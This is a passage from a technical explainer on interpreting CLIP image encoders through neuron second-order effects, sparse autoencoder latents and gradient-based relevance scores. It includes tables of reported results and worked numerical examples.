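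LayerNorm needs more care here than in the head decomposition because the neuron's output passes through the LayerNorm before each later attention layer as well as the final LayerNorm. Gandelsman and colleagues apply their earlier correction for the final LayerNorm to all of them. Most of the correction's terms are constants, which disappear when an experiment subtracts the mean.

### What the effects look like in ViT-B/32

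To find out which layers matter, Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the second-order effects of all neurons in a layer at once, using averages from about 5,000 ImageNet training images. They then measured text-prompted classification accuracy on the validation set. Accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10, just ahead of the attention layers with the largest direct effects (9 to 11). In a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION data, the largest drop was smaller and the effects were spread across more layers.

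For layer 9 of ViT-B/32, they compared the second-order effects with the indirect ones:

| Effect of the layer's neurons | Accuracy after mean-ablation | Variance explained by the first principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |

Removing the second-order effects does much more damage than removing the indirect effects, which Gandelsman and colleagues attribute to self-repair in the indirect ablation. Duplicate neurons within the layer cannot be the reason, because both ablations cover the whole layer. However, the two ablations differ in more than self-repair. The indirect ablation runs the later layers again, so normalisation adjusts and the later MLPs receive different inputs. The second-order ablation subtracts terms from a sum the model has already computed and leaves the other terms unchanged. The 29.6% therefore measures how much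 information those terms hold, and a working model with the neurons switched off would not necessarily perform that badly.

The CLIP neuron study lacks a control that Kousar and Zia's experiments suggest would be useful. They compared each real ablation with a disturbance of the same size whose entries they had shuffled. In MambaVision, the shuffled disturbance did almost the same damage, so most of the loss came from the disturbance's size and location. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, real ablations did more damage than shuffled disturbances, by up to 4.2 percentage points.

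Each neuron's effect is also concentrated in a few images. Gandelsman and colleagues found that accuracy changed little when they kept a neuron's effect on the images where it was large and replaced it with its average on the rest. Accuracy fell significantly when they replaced it on only the 100 images where it was largest. They conclude that a neuron matters for less than 2% of images. The same trends appeared on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

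The third finding makes it possible to label neurons. A layer-9 neuron's effect combines 24 fixed vectors, so it could in principle point in many different directions depending on the image. In practice a single direction r, multiplied by a coefficient x(I) for image I, is a good substitute:

φ(I) ≈ x(I) r + b

Here r is the first principal component of the neuron's largest effects, and b is the neuron's average effect. Replacing every neuron's effect in a layer with this approximation barely changed accuracy, even though the single direction explains only 48.2% of the variance, as the table shows. The remaining variance evidently does little to separate ImageNet's classes, but it could still matter for a task that depends on other distinctions.

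### Describing a neuron in words

Because r lies in the image-text space, one can write it approximately as a weighted sum of a few text embeddings:

r ≈ γ₁t₁ + γ₂t₂ + … + γₘtₘ

Gandelsman and colleagues choose the texts with orthogonal matching pursuit. This algorithm picks the text that best matches the part of r still unexplained, refits all the weights, and repeats until it has m texts. A negative weight means the neuron pushes the embedding away from that text. The candidates were either the 10,000 or 30,000 most common English words or about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for the ImageNet classes. With 128 texts per neuron, classification accuracy came close to the original. Short lists worked better with full descriptions than with single words, but the difference disappeared as the lists grew.

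These are some of the highest-ranked texts for four neurons in layer 9. All have positive weights.

| Neuron | From the image descriptions | From the common words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | "Picture with falling snowflakes" | "snowy", "frost", "advent" |
| 391 | "Image with a traditional wooden sled"; "Image with a wooden cutting board" | "woodworking", "cedar" |
| 2137 | "Photo with a lime garnish"; "Image with candies in glass containers" | "refreshments", "gelatin", "sour" |
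| 2914 | "Photo that features a stretch limousine"; "Image capturing a suit with pinstripes" | "motorhome", "yacht", "cabriolet" |

The first two neurons have fairly coherent descriptions, but neuron 2914 does not. Its direction points towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet", a kind of convertible, and it has its largest effects on images of cars and boats. Its descriptions also include a Bullmastiff's neck folds. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives a similar example from another kind of vision-language model, a neuron that responds strongly to both donuts and carrots. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to separate concepts mixed in this way.

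The descriptions are less certain than they look in the table. The researchers checked them by eye against each neuron's top images, and they show only the first four of up to 128 texts. When they displayed a neuron's top 50 images instead of its top ten, they saw additional concepts that the four texts did not cover.

### How a shared neuron turns an unrelated object into evidence

Suppose a classifier chooses between "horse" and "automobile", with text embeddings t₁ and t₂. Apart from the constant b and the division by the embedding's length, a neuron changes the lead of "automobile" over "horse" by

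x(I) · (r · t₂ − r · t₁)

This expression does not show what activated the neuron. If yachts and cabriolets activate the same neuron, and its direction is closer to "automobile" than to "horse", then a yacht behind a horse raises the relative score for "automobile". If one neuron added 0.003 to the difference between the cosines (an invented figure), ten such neurons would add 0.03, enough to multiply the odds of "automobile" by about 20. Other neurons that respond only to yachts, or only to horses, may outweigh them.

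Gandelsman and colleagues call these cues spurious. In a narrower sense of the term, an object is a spurious cue only if it tends to appear with the class in the training data. A neuron that represents both an object and a class can make the object count as evidence for the class even when the two don't tend to appear together, so checking the training images for co-occurrence might never reveal the problem.

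The researchers tested the idea with generated images. For a pair of CIFAR-10 classes, they selected the 100 neurons whose directions best separated the two class names and collected the words with the most weight in those neurons' descriptions. A language model wrote image descriptions that combined these words with the name of one class and left out the other, and an image generator produced 100 pictures from them. The researchers repeated this three times for each pair and removed by hand any picture that contained the wrong class or lacked the right one.

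On average, the classifier mistook 22.7 of 100 dog pictures for deer. In the other four tasks, which used pictures of horses, birds and ships, it made the intended error on 5.3 to 8.0 of 100. Words from randomly chosen neurons produced at most 1.3 errors per 100, so adding odd objects to a picture was rarely enough by itself. Words taken from the neurons' indirect effects produced 6.3 errors for dogs and deer, and words whose embeddings best matched the difference between the class names produced at most 5.0 in any task.

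The dog result is clear, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across the repetitions, but some of the others are not. For birds misclassified as frogs, the neuron method scored 8.0 with a standard deviation of 4.5, while the similar-word baseline scored 5.0 with a standard deviation of 2.9. The results for horses and automobiles overlap in the same way. The study supports the claim that neuron descriptions reveal cues that a comparison of class names would miss, but the classifier still labeled most of the pictures correctly. Heatmaps of misclassified examples show that the added objects contributed most to the wrong class. Showing that the selected neurons caused the errors would also require ablating those neurons on the same pictures and checking whether the classifier then labels them correctly.

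The neurons' activation maps can also be used to locate objects. Gandelsman and colleagues averaged the maps of the 200 neurons most relevant to a class name and correctly labelled 78.1% of pixels as object or background, compared with 76.5% for the head decomposition on the same model. The neuron maps covered more of each object than the head maps, which concentrated on its most distinctive parts.

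### Neuron-head pairs in ResNet versions of CLIP

Some CLIP models use a ResNet, a convolutional network, as the image encoder. Each ResNet block applies a non-linear function (ReLU) after adding its output to the residual stream, so the contributions of early layers cannot be separated into terms of a sum. Only the last step is easy to split, where an attention-pooling layer combines the outputs of the final convolutional block into the image embedding.

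Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, split this step into pairs of one neuron and one attention head. Let z(i,n) be the activation of neuron n at position i, α(i,h) the attention weight of head h, and W(n,h) the row of the head's matrix that belongs to the neuron. The pair contributes

r(n,h) = [Σᵢ α(i,h) z(i,n)] · W(n,h)

In OpenAI's RN50x16, replacing each neuron-head pair's contribution with a single direction kept ImageNet accuracy at 70.7%, the same as the intact model. Doing this for whole neurons reduced accuracy to 66.9%, and using four directions per neuron gave only 70.0%. Pairs lose nothing because a pair's contribution is by definition a number times a fixed vector. The loss for whole neurons shows that in these models a neuron's effect changes direction depending on which heads process its output, so a single label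 describes the neuron incompletely.

The pairs are also sparse. Keeping a fixed 20% of them and averaging out the rest lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Some pairs isolate a narrower concept than their neuron does. Neuron 624 responds to butterflies, and its pairing with head 21 responds most to clothing with butterflies on it. The text description didn't include the clothing, since the pair's top words were "butterfly" and, with a negative weight, "roses". Bu and Gandelsman recognised the clothing from the images, and found other sub-concepts by having ChatGPT compare top images and then inspecting the results themselves.

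Some neuron-head pairs still respond to unrelated images, so the decomposition does not remove polysemanticity. Bu and Gandelsman count far more pairs than neurons with tightly clustered top images, but with 48 heads there are 48 times as many pairs as neurons, so the raw count is weak evidence that a typical pair is less polysemantic. Car photographs grouped by year provide better evidence that the labels are informative. The contributions of pairs chosen for "yellow" and "convertible" tracked the presence of those concepts, with average correlations of 0.85 and 0.71.

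### What these paths leave out

The second-order effect holds attention weights fixed, but neurons also help determine them. A neuron's output enters the queries and keys that a later head uses to compute attention, so it can change which patches the head attends to without adding much to the embedding. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) studied "register neurons", whose large activations distort attention maps. Moving these activations to one extra token removed the artefacts from the original model's map. Bu and Gandelsman found fewer than 18 neurons in a ResNet CLIP that strongly affect how much attention goes to the last image token, which receives a large share of attention in every image. The formulas for φ and r(n,h) do not account for this influence.

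Tracing neurons through attention heads also misses how neurons influence each other. A neuron's contribution to a token can activate or suppress neurons in later MLPs, which may reinforce its effect or cancel it, as the counterweights do in language models. Gandelsman and colleagues mention this as a possible reason many of their generated pictures failed to mislead the classifier. A neuron that favours "dog" may stay inactive when another neuron favours "frog", so a cue that looks strong in one neuron's description can have no effect in a picture that also contains the other object.

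## Splitting the image embedding into learned concepts

A neuron that responds to both yachts and convertibles makes a poor explanation, because a large contribution from it could come from either. But a concept could correspond to any direction in the embedding space, not just to a single neuron or head, and a vector with 1,024 entries can encode far more than 1,024 concepts if only a few are present in any one image. Researchers call this superposition, and they call a set of concept directions a dictionary. A suitable dictionary turns an image embedding into a short list of weighted concepts. The directions can come from a list of words chosen in advance or from a network that learns them from images.

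### Concepts from a fixed list

SpLiCE, which Bhalla and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes its directions from language. It embeds a fixed vocabulary with CLIP's text encoder, stacks the results as the columns of a matrix C, and looks for non-negative weights w that minimise

‖Cw − x‖² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ

The first term makes the weighted sum of words resemble the image embedding x. The second penalizes the total weight, which drives most weights to zero. Because image and text embeddings occupy separate regions, SpLiCE first subtracts from each embedding the average for its type. It might describe a photograph of a dog in a park as "dog", "lawn" and "leash", with a weight for each word.

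Every direction already has a name, but the method can only return words from its vocabulary. If most pictures of one class carry a photographer's watermark and the vocabulary has no word for watermarks, the watermark's part of the embedding either adds weight to words with nearby embeddings or stays in the remainder that Cw does not reproduce. Dreyer and colleagues raise this objection to predefined concept sets in general, because unexpected and spurious features are the ones most likely to be missing from a list.

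### How a sparse autoencoder learns its directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no word list. Dreyer and colleagues apply one to the class token z after the last layer, just before the final LayerNorm and projection, and write it as

z = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a learned direction of length one, the same for every image. The activation aᵢ is the strength of that direction in this image. The bias b is a fixed offset, and the error ε is the part of the embedding that the other terms don't reproduce. A latent is one direction together with its activations.

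An encoder computes the activations. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, write this step as

a = σ(Wᵀ(z − b))

where W is a learned matrix and σ is a function that sets most of the values to zero. In the top-k version that Dreyer and colleagues use, σ keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. They train 30,000 latents with k = 64, so about 0.2% of the dictionary is active for any image. Older SAEs penalise the total activation instead, much as SpLiCE penalises the total weight, and the number of active latents then varies. Under the top-k rule, a photograph of a blank wall gets the same allowance as one of a crowded street. A variant called BatchTopK sets the limit for a whole batch, so some images can use more latents than others.

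Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the bias until the reconstruction is close to the original across ImageNet's training images, without using class names or captions. Because each image can use only a few directions, giving a recurring pattern its own direction helps reconstruction, which is why the directions might correspond to concepts. But the loss rewards only accurate, sparse reconstruction, so experiments are needed to test whether a person would recognise the resulting patterns.

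The equation always holds because ε is defined as the difference between the original and the reconstruction. When Dreyer and colleagues calculate how much each latent contributes to a score, they treat b and ε as two extra components that are always active. Part of a prediction can therefore come from the error term, which has no name or typical images.

Such an error can contain information that helps the model classify images. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) replaced the features of a ViT-B/32 CLIP model with the reconstruction from a publicly released SAE, which drops the error. ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.8% to 67.5%, and accuracy on a collection of flower species fell from 73.3% to 69.5%. That SAE was trained only on ImageNet, and it evidently reconstructed fine distinctions between flowers less well. A cue that is rare in the training images may also end up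 in the error, since giving it a latent would improve few reconstructions. In a small SAE trained on bird photographs, Klotz and colleagues found no good match for purple underparts, which very few of the birds have.

### Naming a latent

Dreyer and colleagues name latents with a procedure from SemanticLens, an earlier framework for labelling network components:

1. Collect the images that activate the latent most strongly.
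2. Embed them with a separate labelling model and average the embeddings to get x̄.
3. Embed every candidate label t, and also an empty text t₀.
4. Compute the semantic alignment of each label, s(t) = cos(x̄, t) − cos(x̄, t₀), and choose the label with the highest value.

The subtraction is meant to make scores comparable between latents, since some sets of images have a fairly high cosine with any text. It does not change which label scores highest for a latent, because it lowers every label's score for that latent by the same amount. A negative score means that the images match an empty text better than they match the label.

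The candidate labels were the class names of ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with roughly 21,000 classes. The method therefore still relies on a fixed list to name latents, but this does less harm than in SpLiCE, which would have no latent for watermarks to inspect. Here, a watermark latent gets the closest class name with a low score, which is a sign that a researcher should look at the images.

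The labelling model, MobileCLIP-S2, is itself a small CLIP model, so it may share the faults it is used to find. Suppose a user means the bird by "crane", but both models place construction machines close to that text. A latent that responds to these machines then gets the label "crane" with a high score, and a search for poorly aligned latents misses it. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that spurious correlations and ambiguous language may affect the labelling model. Looking at the latent's top images guards against this better than using a second CLIP model, because a person can see that the images contain no birds.

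### What the latents of ViT-L/14 encode

Dreyer and colleagues trained 30,000 latents for ViT-L/14, of which 17,455 were active on at least 20 images, the minimum they set for analysis. These latents received 5,363 distinct labels, compared with fewer than 500 for the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA). The largest encoder, ViT-H/14, had over 20% more distinct labels than ViT-B/16.

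Comparing label counts gives the SAE an advantage over PCA because the SAE has many more components. ViT-L/14's class token has 1,024 entries, so PCA can produce at most 1,024 components. The SAE had 17,455 latents, each of which could add a new label, and averaged about one new label for every three latents. Its label count is good evidence that the dictionary covers a wide range of concepts, but weaker evidence that a typical latent is more specific than a typical principal component.

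To measure whether a latent has a recognisable theme, Dreyer and colleagues use a score called clarity. It is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of images that strongly activate the latent:

clarity = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σ cos(xⱼ, xₖ), summed over all j ≠ k

Here n is 20, and the embeddings come from the labelling model. Most latents had low clarity, but clarity correlated at 0.75 with how strongly the latents activated on those same images. Dreyer and colleagues therefore conclude that the weak latents are mostly the unclear ones, while the latents that matter most to predictions tend to be easier to interpret. They also found that latents active on more images tend to be clearer, contrary to the common assumption that rarer activation makes a latent easier to interpret. A latent with low clarity may still have a theme, since latents that respond to writing, like those Liu and colleagues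 found, would also score low.

To find concepts outside the label set, Dreyer and colleagues selected latents with an average activation above 3.0 on their top 20 images and low alignment with every ImageNet-21k class. Some represented clip art, game renderings, US states and pairs of similar-looking objects. Others responded to image captions, watermarks, the letter O or the digit 0, car logos and electronics brands. Several of these could plausibly act as shortcuts. For example, a watermark may be a strong clue to where a photograph came from, even though it is unrelated to the object shown. The embedding encodes these concepts, since they appear in the dictionary, but measuring their relevance to a given prediction requires a separate calculation.

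### Checking latents against annotated concepts

Clarity and label counts both rely on a CLIP model's outputs. Klotz and colleagues instead compared latents with human-annotated concepts. They trained SAEs on class-token embeddings from CLIP's ViT-L/14 and from DINOv2. The dictionaries had 128 to 4,096 latents, usually with 32 active at a time. The annotations came from CUB, which has bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes such as "striped breast", and from COCO, which has everyday scenes labelled with 80 object categories.

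Their first test treats each latent as a yes-or-no detector that is positive whenever its activation is above zero. The F1 score measures agreement with an annotation, and is high only if most images that activate the latent have the attribute and most images with the attribute activate the latent. Since an SAE may split one concept among several latents, the researchers also allow groups of up to three. They pick the best-matching latent, set aside the images it accounts for, and look for another latent that covers the rest. A group detects the attribute if any of its latents is active.

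These groups matched the annotations better than single latents. When the researchers raised the limit to 20 latents in one SAE trained on CUB, half of the attributes needed at most five. But in every type of SAE, the groups matched the annotations much less closely than linear classifiers did on the same embeddings. The embeddings therefore contain information about the attributes that the SAEs do not isolate in individual latents or small groups.

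A good match could still come from context. One latent that matched "sports ball" had four tennis pictures as its top images, and one of them contained no visible ball. For the second test, Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. After removing failed edits they had 2,933 pairs of birds, in which one attribute replaces another, and 2,534 pairs of scenes, in which an object disappears. Their score is

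TAPAScore = Δ(added) − Δ(removed)

Each Δ is the average change in the matched latents' yes-or-no output. If the latents for the new attribute always switched on and those for the old one always switched off, the score would reach its maximum of 1 − (−1) = 2. The scenes involve only removals, so their maximum score is 1.

Klotz and colleagues also ran both tests on an SAE with untrained, random weights and on random activations. Matching scores dropped clearly, and the TAPAScore fell almost to zero. This is the best evidence for vision SAEs in this section, because it shows that training produces latents that respond to particular visible attributes. The same controls cast doubt on similarity scores. The monosemanticity score (MS), which like clarity measures how similar a latent's top images are, differed little between trained SAEs and untrained ones or random activations. One likely reason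 is that the images at the far end of any direction, even a random one, resemble each other somewhat. Klotz and colleagues did not test clarity, but clarity values should be compared with a random baseline for the same reason.

Larger dictionaries did worse on some measures. For top-k SAEs on bird images, the match with annotations improved up to 2,048 latents, but the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On scenes, the TAPAScore declined in three of the four SAE types beyond a moderate dictionary size. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionaries and 16 or 32 active latents. Dreyer and colleagues' dictionary is about seven times larger than the largest in these tests, which is a reason for caution, but they also trained it on far more varied images. On CUB, a small dataset, the reconstruction error of two SAE types rose as the dictionary grew. This suggests overfitting,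 so too little data may explain part of the decline in TAPAScore.

The edited pairs also show how selective the latents are. When an edit left an attribute alone, the latents matched to that attribute still switched on or off in an average of 12% of cases for scenes and 21% for birds. Klotz and colleagues consider this drift low. Imperfect edits probably account for some of it, but the rate for birds is still a substantial error rate for anyone using a single latent as evidence about a single picture.

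### Predicting activations from a description

An explanation of a latent should let someone predict when it will be active. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested this for SAEs on three vision encoders (DINOv2, a ViT and SigLIP, a relative of CLIP). Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network's representations are sums over a large set of nearly orthogonal directions, each corresponding to a concept that people understand. SAE training typically aims for a large dictionary, sparse activations and directions that overlap little. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that these conditions are at most necessary, because a dictionary could meet all of them without any of its directions matching a concept that a person would recognise.

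Their test adapts a method from research on language models. They train the SAE on image patches, divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have LLaVA-1.5 describe every cell. A language model, Gemma, proposes a concept based on the descriptions and activations for five of the latent's top images. Gemma then predicts the activations for ten other images, five strongly activating and five random, using only that concept and their cell descriptions. The autointerpretability score (AIS) is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so a perfect explanation scores 1.

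The table gives the range across the nine combinations of three encoders and three datasets. "Vanilla" SAEs penalise total activation, and matching-pursuit SAEs pick their latents one at a time.

| SAE type | Share of latents active | Variance reconstructed | Mean AIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | about 50% | 93–99% | 0.15–0.35 |
| Top-k | about 20% | 90–99% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.28–0.43 |

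All of the SAEs reconstructed the patches well, but none reached an AIS of 0.5. Neither AIS nor MS correlated strongly with any other quality measure. Sparser SAEs tended to have directions that overlapped more, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis requires. In four of the nine top-k set-ups, the overlap measure reached its maximum of 1, whereas it would be close to 0 for a nearly orthogonal dictionary.

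Two controls support the method. Shuffling the cell descriptions reduced the AIS from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score depends on what the descriptions contain. In a survey of 16 people, participants' scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.62 across images (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Because the interval is wide and the survey covered only two latents, "branches" and "water", it shows little more than a positive correlation.

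Low scores are harder to interpret. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that captions discard visual detail and that both LLaVA and Gemma make mistakes, so a coherent latent may get a low AIS because it was described poorly. The poor top-k results are also weak evidence about Dreyer and colleagues' dictionary, because the top-k SAEs kept about a fifth of their latents active, roughly a hundred times the share in that dictionary. The matching-pursuit SAEs, which scored best, are closer to it in sparsity.

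Supporters of SAEs can also cite an experiment with human participants that, as Chiaburu and colleagues note, validated MS when it was introduced. In that work, SAEs on whole-image embeddings scored roughly 0.1 to 0.6, while the patch-level SAEs here scored at most 0.11. Whole-image latents like Dreyer and colleagues' may therefore be easier to interpret than patch-level ones. But if untrained SAEs can score about as well on MS, a high score shows only that the top images look alike, and people's agreement with the score does not show whether the SAE has learned the concept.

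### How much of the image a latent uses

Even an accurate label may not specify what activates a latent. A latent labelled "dog" may respond to the whole animal or just to a patch of fur, a property that Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) call information scope in *Beyond Semantics*. A classifier that relies on fur will treat a fur coat differently from a classifier that relies on the whole animal.

Ro and colleagues measure a latent's scope by shifting the image slightly. From a slightly enlarged picture they take two crops offset by one patch in each direction, so most patches contain the same pixels in both crops but have different positions and surroundings. They run both crops through CLIP and an SAE trained on its patch tokens, then compare where the latent is active within the shared area. They classify the latent as local if the activation stays on the same content, and as global if it moves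 elsewhere, since it then depends on context. The score is the distance the activation has to move between the two activation maps, divided by the diagonal of the shared area and averaged over the latent's top five images.

In ViT-L/14, 27,887 latents counted as local and 4,881 as global. The global latents activated mainly on a few patch tokens with unusually large values, which earlier research had linked to information about the whole image. Ro and colleagues then subtracted each group's part of the reconstruction from the patch embeddings and trained linear classifiers on what remained.

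| Encoder and task | Intact | Global latents removed | Local latents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet accuracy | 74.8% | 75.5% | 64.9% |
| ViT-L/14, ImageNet accuracy | 80.8% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, ImageNet accuracy | 80.7% | 82.1% | 82.9% |
| ViT-L/14, overlap with true object regions | 26.7% | 26.4% | 13.9% |

Removing the local latents halved performance at outlining objects, as expected if they encode what is where. The classification results are less clear. In the 336-pixel model, removing either group improved accuracy, so both groups must carry enough information to identify the class. In ViT-L/14, removing the local group also takes out almost six times as many latents as removing the global group, and the experiment has no control that removes equal numbers at random.

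The shift test shows when a latent's heatmap is misleading for attribution. The bright spot for a global latent can land on empty background and move when the crop changes by a few pixels, so its position doesn't reliably show where the visual evidence is. Ro and colleagues' examples suggest that the top images of global latents also tend to have less in common, which makes those latents harder to name. Their score requires an activation for every patch, so it does not apply directly to latents with a single activation per image, like Dreyer and colleagues'.

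### Training CLIP with a sparse embedding

An SAE has to approximate an embedding that CLIP's training did not make sparse. Qin and colleagues removed the need for this approximation by changing CLIP itself. They enlarged the final projection so that the embedding has 55,296 entries instead of 768, and applied a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. They still trained the model with CLIP's contrastive loss.

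The ReLU encourages sparsity by removing negative entries from the embeddings. In ordinary CLIP, a mismatched image and text can score close to zero because positive and negative products cancel. Without negative entries, the products cannot cancel, so the score is zero only if the image and text have no active entry in common. The loss pushes mismatched pairs apart, so it favours embeddings with few active entries. Qin and colleagues justify this more formally, using earlier proofs that non-negative contrastive learning is equivalent to non-negative matrix factorisation. In their small trials, the ReLU worked better than a top-k rule or an activation penalty, probably because those methods force the embedding to be sparse from the start of training.

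They trained ViT-L/14 models on 2.2 billion image-text pairs and compared them with an ordinary dense model. Lowering the cap from 50 to 40 on the scale that multiplies the cosines during training produced the sparser of the two versions.

| Measure | Dense | Sparse, 0.66% active | Sparser, 0.47% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Average over six ImageNet-type test sets | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
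| Average over fine-grained test sets | 80.4% | 81.0% | 79.9% |
| Right image ranked first for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Right caption ranked first for an image | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

Sparsity barely reduces performance on text-prompted classification, but it makes the models worse at matching images with captions. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models mostly encode the main subject of a picture, while the captions in this test often mention several subjects. An explanation based on a few active entries may therefore be short partly because the model has dropped information about secondary objects.

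On clarity, the sparse models scored 0.549 and 0.559 for ImageNet images, against 0.519 and 0.521 for two published SAEs and 0.485 for the dataset as a baseline. The SAEs' small lead over the baseline fits the doubts about similarity scores, although Qin and colleagues included every image that activated an entry, however weakly, which lowers the values. At least one of the SAEs also belongs to a smaller model, ViT-B/32, so the comparison isn't between like models. Most entries in the sparse model respond to both images and texts, which is a more useful difference because the words that activate an entry most strongly can serve as its name without a separate labelling model. For example, one entry responds to dog roses and rose hips, and another to David Beckham.

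The score in such a model is a sum of products over the active entries, divided by the lengths of the two embeddings, with no error term. The larger projection adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether the gains come from sparsity or from the extra parameters. They also caution that their findings on sparse models do not transfer directly to existing dense ones. Explaining a prediction from a CLIP model already in use still requires an approximate dictionary, which leaves an error term.

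## Measuring how much a component contributes to one prediction

A photograph of a husky in the snow may activate latents for both the dog and the snow, and each matters more for some texts than for others. Relevance measures how much one latent contributed to the score of one image-text pair. The dot products in the head decomposition only approximate relevance, because removing a latent also changes the length of the embedding.

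### Five ways to score a latent

Dreyer and colleagues compare five scores for the latents of the final class token. In the table, y is the cosine score between the image and the text t, aⱼ is the activation of latent j, and uⱼ is the result of passing the latent's direction vⱼ alone through the final LayerNorm and projection.

| Score | Formula | Uses the image | Uses the text |
|---|---|---|---|
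| Logit Lens | cos(uⱼ, t) | No | Yes |
| Activation alone | aⱼ | Yes | No |
| Activation times Logit Lens | aⱼ · cos(uⱼ, t) | Yes | Yes |
| Activation times gradient | aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | aⱼ times the average of ∂y/∂aⱼ between zero and the actual activation | Yes | Yes |

Logit Lens comes from language models, where researchers interpret a vector from the middle of the network by applying the output matrix that the model normally uses only at the end. For a latent, it gives the score the text would get if the embedding contained only that latent. This score is the same for every image, including those in which the latent is inactive, so a "snow" latent may have a high score for "ski slope" even when the photograph shows a beach.

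Logit Lens can also mislead when the model never uses a vector the way the lens assumes. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) applied CLIP's final projection to single patch tokens and compared the results with a text naming the object in the picture. In OpenAI's ViT-L/14, patches on the object scored higher on average than the background in only 4.3% of images, contrary to what people usually expect. No contrastive vision-language model they tested exceeded 22.5%. Most of the ordinary classifiers they tested exceeded 90%, but a few accurate ones also tended to score the background higher. CLIP's training scores only the class token, so it doesn't force the patch tokens to be readable through the same projection.

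This result is compatible with the patch heatmaps from the head decomposition, which located objects well. Those heatmaps use what the late heads pass from each patch to the class token, while Schaffer and colleagues decode the patch tokens themselves. Logit Lens is safer to apply to latents of the final class token because the model sends that token, unlike the patch tokens, through the LayerNorm and the projection.

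### From removing a latent to a gradient

The most direct definition of relevance is the score minus the score with the latent set to zero:

Rⱼ = y − y(aⱼ = 0)

Researchers who study language models call this kind of experiment activation patching. It requires running the rest of the model again for every component. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a straight-line estimate. If y changes at the rate ∂y/∂aⱼ when aⱼ changes slightly, then lowering aⱼ all the way to zero should change y by about −aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ. This gives

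y(aⱼ = 0) ≈ y − aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ, and therefore Rⱼ ≈ aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ

Multiplying a latent's activation by its gradient gives an estimate of how much the latent contributes to a prediction. Dreyer and colleagues adapted this estimate to CLIP. A single backward pass yields the gradients for all latents.

Its two parts are easiest to see without the LayerNorm. Let x be the sum of all the terms aᵢvᵢ, with the bias and the error counted as terms and every latent direction of length one. Differentiating the cosine gives

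aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ = (aⱼ / ‖x‖) · [cos(vⱼ, t) − y · cos(vⱼ, x)]

The fraction in front measures the latent's strength relative to the whole embedding, so a latent that matches the text perfectly still contributes little if it is barely active.

The bracket is the latent's match with the text minus a correction for what the embedding already contains. Part of vⱼ points along x, and adding more of that part only makes x longer, which does not change the cosine. Only the part of vⱼ perpendicular to x can turn the embedding towards the text or away from it, and the bracket equals the dot product of that part with the text direction. The correction is large when the latent points in much the same direction as the embedding and the score is already high.

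With the LayerNorm included, Dreyer and colleagues arrive at the same structure:

aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ ≈ aⱼ · (‖vⱼ − μ(vⱼ)‖ / ‖z − μ(z)‖) · (‖uⱼ‖ / ‖x‖) · [cos(uⱼ, t) − y · cos(uⱼ, x)]

Here z is the class token before the LayerNorm, and μ is the mean of a vector's entries. The two fractions compare the length of the latent with the length of the whole embedding, the first after subtracting the means and the second after the projection. The first cosine in the bracket is the Logit Lens score. The formula assumes the LayerNorm's learned offset is small, but automatic differentiation gives the gradient without that assumption.

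This example uses invented numbers of typical size. Suppose the score is 0.25, which is normal for a good match in CLIP. A latent has a tenth of the embedding's length, and its cosine is 0.15 with the text and 0.10 with the embedding. Its relevance is 0.1 × (0.15 − 0.25 × 0.10) = 0.0125, and removing it would lower the score by 0.0138. The correction, 0.25 × 0.10, subtracts only a sixth of the latent's match with the text because CLIP's scores are low.

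The correction matters even less for the choice between two classes. A latent's relevance to one prompt's lead over another is the difference between its relevance scores for the two prompts, and the correction to that difference is the lead multiplied by cos(vⱼ, x). If the lead is 0.03 and the cosine is 0.10, the correction is 0.003, which is negligible for a latent that matches one prompt better than the other by 0.10.

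### An example with two latents

The straight-line estimate can also fail badly. Take an embedding with two entries, no bias, no error and no LayerNorm. Latent A has direction (1, 0) and activation 3, latent B has direction (0, 1) and activation 1, and the text embedding is (0.8, 0.6), which has length one. The image embedding is (3, 1), so the score is

y = (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6) / √10 = 0.949

Without latent A, the embedding is (0, 1) and the score is 0.6. Without latent B, it is (3, 0) and the score is 0.8. The gradient estimates are

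A: (3/√10) × (0.8 − 0.949 × 0.949) = −0.095

B: (1/√10) × (0.6 − 0.949 × 0.316) = +0.095

| Score | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in y when the latent is removed | 0.349 | 0.149 |
| Activation times gradient | −0.095 | +0.095 |
| Integrated gradients, one latent at a time, ten steps | 0.346 | 0.149 |
| Logit Lens | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Activation alone | 3 | 1 |
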